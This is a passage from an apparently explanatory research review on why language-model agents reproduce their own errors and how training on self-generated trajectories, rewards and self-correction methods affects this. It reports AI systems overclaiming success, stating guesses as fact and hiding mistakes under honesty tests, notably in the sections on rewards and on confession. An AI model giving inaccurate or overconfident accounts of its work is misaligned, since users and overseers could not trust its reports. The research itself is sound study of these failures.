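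The researchers' alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the trajectories, which can still pass on old mistakes, but discards the rules after each task and writes new guidance when needed. It completed 54.7% of the household tasks and 30.6% of the science tasks with Llama 4 Scout, and did best in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. It also learned from past results whether to write guidance and what kind, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from discarding the rules.

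Ortega and colleagues warn that a model's delusions will be confirmed if its text ends up in its own training data. Error reproduction is similar, except that the text returns through the agent's memory, without any retraining. If an agent looking for a mug had known where to look, its repeated choice to open fridges would be good evidence of where mugs are. If it was only following its own rule, only what it found inside the fridges is evidence.

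### Misled without confounding

The AppWorld result doesn't require self-delusion. A receipt is an observation, so an agent that treated all its own actions as interventions would still learn from it. Suppose that 90% of changes succeed and that receipts are correct 99% of the time. After a success receipt, the agent should believe that the change went through with probability

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999

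This calculation doesn't use the agent's own action as evidence. If a researcher has secretly undone the change, the agent will be wrong because its record is false, but its reasoning is sound and none of its beliefs come from confounding.

The rewritten action on AgentCE-Bench is harder to interpret because the researchers changed both the agent's call and the receipt. An agent would leave the slot alone whether it relied on its own choice of value or only on the receipt and the earlier search results.

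The unedited record is better for testing self-delusion because it contains the wrong value the agent entered. A self-deluded agent would take its own entry as a sign that the value was right, so telling it that the value was wrong should help. In a further experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues added a note that identified the wrong entry but didn't give the right one. Recovery was only 1.6 points higher than with an empty note, a difference that could be due to chance. A note with just the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record. The agents' main problem therefore seems to have been finding the right value, although a shortage of steps may have discouraged them from searching again.

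A direct test for self-delusion would edit only an unsupported claim by the agent, such as "the draft is saved", and leave the world and all the receipts unchanged. An agent that treated its words as interventions would still check for the draft, while a self-deluded one would have less reason to. None of these deletion and editing studies ran that test.

Errors can also compound because the first one damages the task. In the AppWorld runs where the change had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same entry again 51% of the time when it saw a false failure receipt, but 4% of the time when it saw the true success receipt. The duplicate is a real fault in the database, and a later agent or person would have to find and remove it however well they reasoned about the history.

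The damage itself was fairly easy to repair in AppWorld. When the receipt was accurate, the models completed 48.9% of tasks with the change present and 45.4% with it missing, a drop of about 3.5 points from having to redo the work. A false receipt lowered the completion rate by three to five times as much. The damage would matter far more if the agent had deleted a file with no backup or paid the wrong account, and with an accurate record the agent would only know what it could no longer fix.

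## Should training on self-generated trajectories remove the confounding?

Training a model on trajectories it generated itself could change how it interprets all trajectories, whereas editing a history changes only one trajectory and leaves the model unchanged. Douglas and colleagues prove that such training can in principle remove self-delusion without anyone revealing the hidden variable, but common training methods can violate the proof's assumptions.

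### Why the model's own attempts are different

Suppose an agent reads a history h, takes an action a and gets back an observation o that depends on a hidden variable θ. In a large collection of such trajectories, o follows a with frequency

P(o | a, h) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a, h) P(θ | a, h)

If the agent is an expert who knows θ, the last factor depends on a, because the expert's choice reveals something about θ. This is the source of the confounding. A model acting on its own picks a using only h. Among trajectories with the same history, it is equally likely to take a given action whatever θ is, so P(θ | a, h) equals P(θ | h), and

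P(o | a, h) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a, h) P(θ | h) = P(o | do(a), h)

The left-hand side is a frequency in the data, which ordinary next-token training can learn. The right-hand side is what an agent should predict about its own action.

The earlier actions in h don't spoil this, since the model chose those without knowing θ too.

In the prize-and-frog example, every expert record ended in a prize. A model that opens boxes at random also produces "box 1, frog" and "box 2, frog", and all four records are equally common. A predictor fitted to these records learns that P(prize | a) = 1/2.

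Training on self-generated trajectories can correct the model even if it was deluded when it generated them. In the five-armed bandit, after three unrewarded pulls of arm 3, an imitator that conditions on its own actions assigns a 58% probability to a reward on the next pull of that arm. In records of its own runs, that next pull is rewarded only about 25% of the time, so training on those records would teach it the lower probability.

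To remove the confounding, the trajectories don't have to come from the same model, as long as whoever generated them didn't know θ, though fixing distribution shift does require the model's own trajectories. A model's own trajectories can also be confounded. Suppose developers put a research paper in the prompt, have the model answer questions about it, and then delete the paper from the training examples. The model knew the author's name from the paper, but the record no longer includes that source, so it resembles an expert's record.

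When a model has partial knowledge, as with the carried digit it usually gets right, a predictor fitted to the model's own trajectories will learn to rely on the model's statements as much as their accuracy warrants.

### What the training has to include

The equation is about observations, which have to come from outside the model. If a model writes that Maxwell is the author and nothing responds, the record contains only that claim and whatever the model wrote next based on it. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining in this case confirms the delusion. The hidden variable also has to vary independently of the model's choices. If the prize were always in box 1 during training, the model would learn to open box 1 and would still be overconfident once the prize moved.

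Training must also use the observations. Developers often compute the loss only on the model's own tokens. If they did this on all of the model's trajectories without scoring them, training would not change the model on average, because no predictor fits a model's samples better than the model itself. The correction has to come from predicting results such as "frog", from an expert's advice, or from a reward.

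Adding a few of the model's own attempts to a large set of expert records may not be enough. If 10% of the records are the model's own and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a predictor will still assign a 95% probability to a prize. It could learn the right probability for each kind of record if it could tell them apart. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that post-trained models recognise text they generated, although it is unclear how well this works when their text alternates with tool results.

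### Keeping only the successful attempts

Developers often sample many attempts, discard the failures and fine-tune the model on the rest. In the two-box example, this removes both kinds of record that end in a frog. The remaining records are half "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize", exactly like the expert's, so the predictor again learns that P(prize | a) = 1.

The model chose a box independently of θ. But success depends on both the choice and θ, so among successful attempts the opened box always contained the prize. Keeping a few failures helps only a little. If developers keep every success and one failure in ten, the predictor will assign a 91% probability to finding the prize in the opened box.

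Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that this kind of selection favours both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, which the model can't reproduce. Russo still proves that exactly imitating one's own successes never lowers the success rate. The gain depends on how much the choice of action affects success. In one example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a player who starts by choosing them equally often improves from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

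Retraining on successes therefore damages the model's predictions, but it can also improve the model's choices. Suppose the model can look inside the boxes before opening one, and does so in one attempt out of ten. It always wins when it looks and wins half the time when it doesn't, so it looked in 18% of its successful attempts. After four rounds of retraining on successes, it would look 64% of the time. Its predictions would still suffer, because every box it opened without looking in the retraining data contained a prize.

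Russo's guarantee applies when the outcome is either success or failure. Asking a model to reach a particular score is riskier. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling game in which this approach fails even with infinite data, because some past players reached the score by chance.

Developers could instead keep every attempt and mark each one as a success or a failure. But if they put the success marker at the start of a new attempt, the model should again expect a prize in whichever box it opens, since every record with that marker ended with a prize. Ortega and colleagues make the same objection to planning methods that condition on reaching a goal. Setting the goal is an action, and it gives no evidence about where the prize is.

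### Learning what to do instead

A model that predicts results correctly still has to learn how to act. In Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, each training run starts with a new θ, which the expert sees and the model doesn't. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then gives the action they would have taken, and the loss is −log of the probability the model assigned to it. The run continues from the model's own action, and the expert's answer is never added to the history.

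The model therefore learns the right response to histories full of its own uninformed actions. The resulting policy is Thompson sampling, in which the model draws a guess about θ from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if the guess were right. In the bandit, it eventually pulls the best arm 60% of the time, as the expert does.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a similar method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), to deal with distribution shift. The imitator acts, an expert gives the right action for the situations the imitator reaches, and the imitator retrains on all the labels collected so far. Ortega and colleagues note that when there is a hidden variable, even an imitator that predicts the expert perfectly needs the expert's answers.

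Swamy and colleagues prove that imitators trained on their own attempts can match the expert's average performance in the long run, if the history eventually reveals the hidden variable and the imitators can recover from early mistakes. For imitators trained only on recordings, the researchers' bound adds up the errors from every step, and on some problems early errors do lower performance by that much.

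Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, tested these ideas on trained networks. They trained a network on a practically unlimited supply of expert runs on the five-armed bandit. The network closely followed the conditioning formula, and performed much worse than the expert once it had to choose the arms itself. This is better evidence than simulations of the formula, because nobody had programmed the network to use it. DAgger solved the problem in three simulated control tasks, including one with a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped.

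DAgger needs an expert available during training, which is expensive, so Vuorio and colleagues also developed a method that uses expert recordings and the imitator's own exploration. One network uses the exploration data to learn to infer the hidden variable from how the world responds. It then infers the hidden variable in each expert recording, and a second network learns what the expert does for each value. The method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third, but it took more training and assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout a trajectory.

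They also prove that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and the expert keeps trying every action in every situation. For example, a long recording of the bandit shows how often each arm gives a reward while θ stays the same. This doesn't help with the two boxes, where each recording ends after one choice. Shao and colleagues also work from fixed recordings, but they have to assume that any noise hidden from the expert adds to the action and becomes independent after a known number of steps.

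Reward-based learning requires only a way to act and a score for the result, so it doesn't need an expert. It can also find a better policy than imitation can. An expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to look inside the boxes, so both counterfactual teaching and DAgger would teach the model to open one at random. A model rewarded for finding prizes could learn to look first. Similarly, an agent trained to imitate people who already know which files exist may never learn to check the directory.

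| Method | What it needs | Policy it reaches | Result with two boxes and a chance to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual teaching | An expert who knows θ and responds during the model's attempts | Thompson sampling | Guesses and wins half the time |
| DAgger | The same, with labels for the situations the model reaches | The same, if the model can use the whole history | Guesses and wins half the time |
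| Vuorio and colleagues' method | Expert recordings and an environment to explore | Approximately the same | Guesses and wins half the time |
| Reward-based learning | An environment and a score | The highest-scoring policy it can find | Can learn to look and always win |

But a reward can't reinforce looking if the model almost never looks. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on millions of puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes only a hammer will. After the key had failed twice, the hammer was the better choice. When players in the training games switched at that point in at most one of 232 decisions, the models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 reinforcement learning runs. They became even less likely to try the hammer, because training kept rewarding the key. When players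 switched in one of 232 decisions, models given four or eight times as much training learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. The player flips one switch at a time. The first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five were random. The experts in the recordings knew the whole code, so they flipped only the switches that were wrong, and every recording ended with a token for success.

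The researchers trained a small transformer on these recordings, then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. They also trained a third model on random play, without any expert recordings.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert recordings, then its own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | Not reported | 0.05% |

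The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of the success token and the correct probabilities. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

Retraining removed most of the false belief, but the model still had no information about the correct settings for the last five switches. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the others once will try six of the 32 possible endings and open the lock 19% of the time. Both versions of the model did slightly worse than this. With enough turns, a player could try all 32. With the false belief mostly gone, the model could have kept searching after a failure, but its success rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that it rarely did.

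The researchers say they measured delusion as in their formal definition, but the two don't match. The definition compares the actions of someone who knows the hidden variable with the actions of someone who doesn't:

D_KL(p(a | θ) || p(a))

With the two boxes, this equals log 2, or about 0.69, because an informed player always picks the right box and an uninformed one picks it half the time. It would still be 0.69 after the model had learned that its guesses often fail, so it measures missing knowledge. The experiment measured predictions of success, which the proof is about and which matter for self-delusion.

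The result supports the derivation in a case that suits it well. The hidden code stayed fixed during each attempt, the outcome was never ambiguous, and the retraining was ordinary supervised learning, without a reward. The experiment also lacked a comparison model that got the same amount of extra training on expert recordings.

Their other experiment, on tic-tac-toe, tests predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model predicts that its own later moves will be as poor as other players'. It can't test self-delusion because the whole board is visible. Training only on successes corrects this incoherence. In the card game described earlier, the share of games a model opens with a diamond, the better choice, rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds and then to four-fifths as it retrains only on its own wins.

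The researchers trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to play as a winner against random opponents. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining on its own games, and to 0.83 after two. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory guarantees a fall only in the limit of many rounds, so the rise doesn't contradict it, but the measure doesn't explain why the model played better.

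### Rewards, penalties and false claims

Reward-based training can leave a false claim in place even when honesty earns a higher reward. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a model has opened one without seeing inside. It must state the probability that it found the prize, and its reward is 1 minus the squared error. Claiming certain success earns either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, while honestly stating a probability of 0.5 always earns 0.75.

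Now suppose the pretrained model claims success 99% of the time, because people who write such reports have usually seen the prize. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which helps keep the text fluent. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × D_KL(new model || pretrained model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the odds of claiming success over admitting doubt are the pretrained odds, 99 to 1, multiplied by exp(−0.25/β), where 0.25 is the difference in expected reward.

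| β | How often the best policy claims success |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 0.04% |

These figures describe the optimum, so more training on the model's own attempts wouldn't change them. The penalty preserves part of the overconfidence that came from imitating people who knew. Real agents can be very overconfident about finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini's estimated chance of success was 77% on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time.

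Removing the penalty wouldn't necessarily make the model learn to admit doubt quickly. If it admits doubt in 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain an admission. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models needed about 35 groups with a successful example of the new behaviour for an even chance of learning it. With the same threshold, this model would need about 240 groups in total, or about 22,000 if it admitted doubt once in 10,000 attempts. The threshold depends on the training method, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

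The reward may also favour the false claim. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Claiming success then earns 0.5 on average and admitting doubt earns 0, so training would push the model to claim success even more than 99% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used it. A benchmark isn't a training reward, but they argue that developers optimise their models to do well on benchmarks.

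They propose that each question state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and 0 points for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a model that claimed to have found the prize after a blind guess would lose 1 point on average.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model states a guess as fact, while self-delusion concerns what the model infers from that statement afterwards. A model trained on its own attempts might learn that its guesses are right half the time and still claim success because the grading rewards it. For example, it could tell a user that it had saved a draft and then check whether the draft was there.

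## Does reinforcement learning remove it in practice?

Reinforcement learning can make models better at handling their own mistakes, but the gain depends heavily on what the training rewards and whether the training histories include failed attempts. Most experiments use mathematics, games or simulated tools, where the model can see or work out everything it needs, so they provide more evidence about copying, missing corrections and distribution shift than about hidden facts.

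### Revising a first answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each of 500 competition maths problems. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same message every time, whether or not the first solution was right.

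The model solved 52.6% of the problems on the first attempt and only 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%, which is 30% of those it had first solved. A model that treated its own solutions as an expert's work should have kept more of them, although the message did suggest that something was wrong.

The researchers first tried to teach revision by imitation. They collected the model's own two-attempt transcripts, kept those in which a wrong answer became a right one, and fine-tuned the model on them. The drop in accuracy from the first attempt to the second grew from 11.2 points to 14.2. When they instead trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones sampled separately, accuracy rose by 1.8 points between attempts. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, the fine-tuned model stopped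 changing its answers.

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. One is distribution shift. During fine-tuning on the pairs, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new attempts. The same thing happened in a coding test, where fine-tuning on pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

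The other reason is called behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Training on the model's own attempts doesn't prevent this. When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't widen. On the training problems, a model gets as much reward for answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer as it does for learning to revise.

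The correction examples also had a hidden variable, the verdict of the answer checker that had decided which solutions needed revising. A model imitating the examples had to decide whether to revise without seeing that verdict. The problem resembles imitating an expert who can see which box holds the prize, though Kumar and colleagues don't describe it in these terms.

Their own method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for letting its first attempts drift from those of the original model, so it can't succeed simply by answering better at the start. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

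α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns an extra α, spoiling a right one costs α, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
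| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

The change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4, but 14.4 of those points came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The prompt also contributed a lot to the low starting point, since a different prompting method reduced the original model's drop in accuracy to 1.0 point without any training.

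SCoRe produced more actual correction in programming. The share of problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro changed from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the gain from a second attempt rose from 3.0 points to 12.2. These are old models, and SCoRe trained them for only one round of revision, but it was among the first methods to show that a model could learn to revise its own work without outside feedback.

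### Why artificial errors teach so little

If a model's training text lacks corrections, adding some is a possible remedy that would take less compute than reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this on three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones and followed each wrong step with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the announcement and the correction but not the error.

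The inserted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the researchers collected 100 mistakes from versions of the models trained only on correct solutions, and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each one. At least 95% of the real mistakes exactly matched an artificial one. Yet the training raised multiplication accuracy by less than five points for every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

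The models had learned to catch the artificial errors but often missed real ones:

| Model and task | Artificial errors noticed | Real errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even Qwen2.5-Math, which noticed most real multiplication errors, corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original wrong step. Wu and colleagues also write that models that noticed an error without fixing it almost always repeated the step. That doesn't quite fit Qwen2.5-Math's results, because it had noticed about 63% of the multiplication errors it failed to correct but repeated only a quarter of them.

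The model has just said that the step is wrong, so self-delusion about that step wouldn't explain this, but a similar inference could still be involved. In the training solutions, whoever wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" always knew the right step already. The model has learned to write the announcement, but it has no better step to offer, and its most likely continuation is the step it produced before.

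Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to a mismatch in context. The artificial errors had the right digits but were placed at random, while a model's own errors depend on the problem and the working so far. A model's own errors also tend to occur on steps it finds hard, so part of the drop is probably because the model is unable to correct them. This inability explains less of the drop in Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one.

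The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have succeeded, because the researchers didn't use it. The "real" errors came from a sister model trained on correct solutions, not from the model that had to correct them. Still, the results agree with Kumar and colleagues' finding that training a model to correct errors it didn't make transfers poorly to correcting its own.

### Putting failed attempts in the history

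In reinforcement learning on single answers, a model sees the slips inside its own reasoning, but never an earlier answer that turned out to be wrong. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) changed only this, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 8,000 questions with between one and five attempts allowed at each. After a wrong answer, the model received a message saying that it was wrong and asking it to try again. A right answer at any attempt earned 1 point, with no deduction for earlier failures.

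On five maths benchmarks, a second attempt raised this model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, compared with a rise from 42.3% to 43.2% for the same model trained on single answers. The first model fixed about 13% of its wrong answers and the second fixed under 2%, although both had trained on their own attempts for a reward.

The test is easier than Kumar and colleagues' because the model is always told whether it was wrong. It doesn't have to find the mistake, and it never has the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Repeating a failed answer also can't earn the reward, which removes the incentive that caused behaviour collapse. Chung and colleagues don't compare the second attempt with a fresh one made without the history, so the gain may come from ignoring the first attempt rather than learning from it.

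*Pigeonholing* tests the effect of a history of mistakes without any such message. The researchers trained small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, either in the ordinary way or with wrong answers inserted into the conversation. They then tested the models on conversations in which the model appeared to have already given three wrong answers. Each score below is an average over three benchmarks.

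| Model and type of question | Before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After training with inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, logical | 22.2% | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, social | 15.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, logical | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, social | 42.6% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, logical | 58.8% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, social | 45.8% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

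Ordinary reinforcement learning helped Gemma somewhat and the Qwen models very little. Training with inserted errors helped a lot on the social questions, but on the logical ones only Gemma improved by a large amount. If every answer in the training histories was wrong, a model could also have learned to avoid whatever it had said before, which would hurt it in ordinary conversations.

The improvement did not reliably carry over to live conversations in which the models made their own mistakes. This matches what Wu and colleagues found with supervised training. *Pigeonholing* points out that a model facing its own wrong answer often has two problems. The answer misleads it, and it may not be able to solve the question anyway. The paper's training addresses only the first problem.

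The same work tested the commercial models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had definitely been through reinforcement learning and could reason before answering. On 43 problems about shapes, wrong answers in the model's earlier turns lowered accuracy by an average of 37%. All three models also changed sides on controversial questions. When one of their own earlier turns contained the view they normally rejected, 28% of their answers switched to it, compared with 18% when a user held that view.

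This suggests that the training these models had received wasn't enough. But the test conversation is odd because the user keeps asking the same question and never comments on the answers. A model could reasonably take the silence as acceptance. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less accuracy than small models did when given incorrect drafts of maths solutions.

### Bandits again

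Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, test the setting closest to the example in the self-delusion argument. They had Gemma 2 models play bandits with 5, 10 or 20 arms for 50 rounds. Before each choice, the model received a list of its past pulls and their rewards and wrote out brief reasoning.

To test whether models choose an action just because it appears often in their history, the researchers wrote histories of random arm pulls and repeated the last pull up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. It was usually greedy, choosing the arm with the best reward among those already tried. In ordinary play with ten arms, it never tried about a third of them.

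The small model's behaviour looks like that of the imitator that grows more confident in an arm each time it pulls that arm and loses, but two details fit copying better. First, the self-delusion argument doesn't explain why the fault nearly vanished in the larger model. Second, the prompt described the model as a bandit algorithm, which doesn't know the best arm. Such an algorithm chooses based only on the rewards it has seen, so its choices add no evidence about which arm is best, and conditioning on them gives the same beliefs as treating them as interventions.

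Greediness is also different from the self-delusion that the argument predicts. A greedy agent responds to rewards but stops exploring too soon, whereas a self-deluded agent discounts bad results from its favourite arm. The two would look the same in a log that showed only which arm the agent settled on.

Reinforcement learning on the 2-billion-parameter model's own reasoning made it less likely to repeat its most frequent choice and led it to try more arms. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent arm fell from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high after many repetitions. The share of arms the model tried fell during the first 10,000 updates before it rose, and a bonus of 1 point for each untried arm raised it further, from 50% to 70%.

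Imitation worked even better here. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 32,000 games played by UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms with high average rewards and arms it has rarely tried. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as UCB, with or without written reasoning. Vuorio and colleagues' network failed when it imitated an expert who knew the best arm. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they fit the argument well, because UCB's choices depend only on the record.

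The 27-billion-parameter model failed in another way. When asked to work through UCB's calculation and then act on it, the model identified the right arm in its written reasoning 87% of the time. Even then, it usually chose the best arm it had already tried instead. An agent can therefore reason correctly and still choose wrongly, and an experimenter who looks only at the choices could mistake this for a false belief.

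In tic-tac-toe, where the whole board is visible, reinforcement learning raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average score against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Against a strong search program, its average score rose from −0.95 to 0, the score for a draw. The model needed a list of legal moves in its prompt to play this well.

### When only the outcome earns a reward

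An agent that fails six times and then succeeds earns the same outcome reward as one that succeeds at once. Wang and colleagues found that inserted failures lowered success in the household tasks. They also trained agents to solve maths problems by running code (ReTool), read charts with visual tools (OpenThinkImg) and complete tasks in the simulated household (ALFWorld). They measured the share of the agent's history that consisted of failed actions and error messages.

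The added signal is the fraction of an agent's tool calls that ran without an error. The simpler of the two methods tested adds this fraction to the reward for success. The other, called TFAS, compares several attempts at the same task twice, once on success and once on this fraction, then puts both comparisons on the same scale and combines them.

| Task and model size | Untrained | Reward for success only | Valid calls added to the reward | TFAS |
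|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| ReTool, 8B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 2.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 18.1% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 10.1% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 6.7% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 2.8% |

In all six cases, training that rewarded only success left more failed text in the history than no training did, though some of the increases were tiny. TFAS cut the share of failed text by 26.5% to 67.7% compared with rewarding only success, and it produced the highest task accuracy in every case.

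Adding a reward for valid calls directly to the reward for success made things worse in three cases. In ALFWorld with the smaller model, fewer runs contained an error (67%, down from 84%), but failed text took up about half of the history in the runs that did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the two rewards, which shifts from task to task under this method but stays fixed under TFAS. Success dominates the comparison when only some attempts succeed, while valid calls are all that can separate the attempts when every one fails.

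This is good evidence that agents trained with an outcome reward don't reliably learn to avoid failed actions. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the household agents learned almost nothing from that reward. Their success rates went from 17.9% to 17.8% and from 31.4% to 31.2% after training.

It's also unclear whether TFAS made agents less sensitive to the errors that remained. With the 8-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the success rate in runs with at least one error was 52.4% after TFAS and 21.0% after outcome-only training. With the 4-billion-parameter model in OpenThinkImg, it was lower after TFAS, at 10.7% versus 19.4%. The trained agents made different errors, so these figures reflect changes in both the errors and how the agents handled them. Inserting the same failed turns before and after training would separate the two effects.

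### Confessing to its own errors

In a 2026 experiment on honesty, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a case where training a model on its own mistakes worked less well, despite the reasons above for doing so. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits it when asked. One version used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given when it answered each question ten times, and the other used wrong answers it never gave. The questions and the format were the same.

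The researchers then told the models to argue for an answer and hide any mistake, and measured how much more often the models confessed to wrong answers than to right ones. The difference was 48 points after training on foreign errors and 5 points after training on the model's own errors, which was no better than without training. Training on foreign errors also made the model reveal hidden goals far more often, but it reduced accuracy. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally got right, the model trained on foreign errors got 48% wrong, compared with 11% for the one trained on its own errors.

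The training's poor transfer doesn't seem to depend on how strongly GPT-4.1 believed its own mistakes. If it did believe them, the training would have taught it to deny things it thought were true. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing mistakes the model made rarely with ones it made most of the time, and both kinds of training data transferred equally badly.

On the measure closest to self-correction, training on the model's own errors did better. When shown a wrong answer that GPT-4.1 tended to give, the model trained on such errors rejected it 47% of the time and the other model 27%. Both rejected errors that were not GPT-4.1's own 89% of the time. The poor result therefore concerns honesty under pressure and honesty about hidden goals, rather than spotting one's own factual mistakes. The study used supervised fine-tuning on a single model, mostly with one random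 seed, so it is weak evidence of what training with a reward would have done.

### Four changes that come together

When developers turn a chat model into a reasoning model, they usually change four things. The model trains on its own attempts, a reward scores those attempts, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the software deletes that reasoning from later turns. The Qwen3 reasoning models, which did not self-condition on the running sum, had all four. Several of the experiments above vary one of these while holding most other things fixed:

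| Change | Most useful comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own text | Own errors against foreign errors in honesty training (Chaurasia and colleagues) | Better at rejecting its own errors, worse transfer to other kinds of honesty |
| Reward | Success alone against success mixed with valid calls (Wang and colleagues) | 26.5–67.7% less failed text |
| Reasoning before answering | Reinforcement learning on bandits with and without written reasoning (Schmied and colleagues) | Without reasoning, the trained model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned |
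| Deleting old reasoning | None | Unknown |

The padlock experiment offers more direct evidence on the first change, because its retraining used no reward. When Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in SCoRe's second stage with fine-tuning on the model's own successful revisions, the gain from a second attempt fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. That comparison changes two things, because fine-tuning on successful revisions also leaves out the failed ones.

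Sinha and colleagues found with Gemma 3 that written reasoning alone does not stop a model from conditioning on its earlier errors. To test whether deleting old reasoning matters, researchers could run a reasoning model on the same running-sum task twice, once with that reasoning left in the history and once without it.

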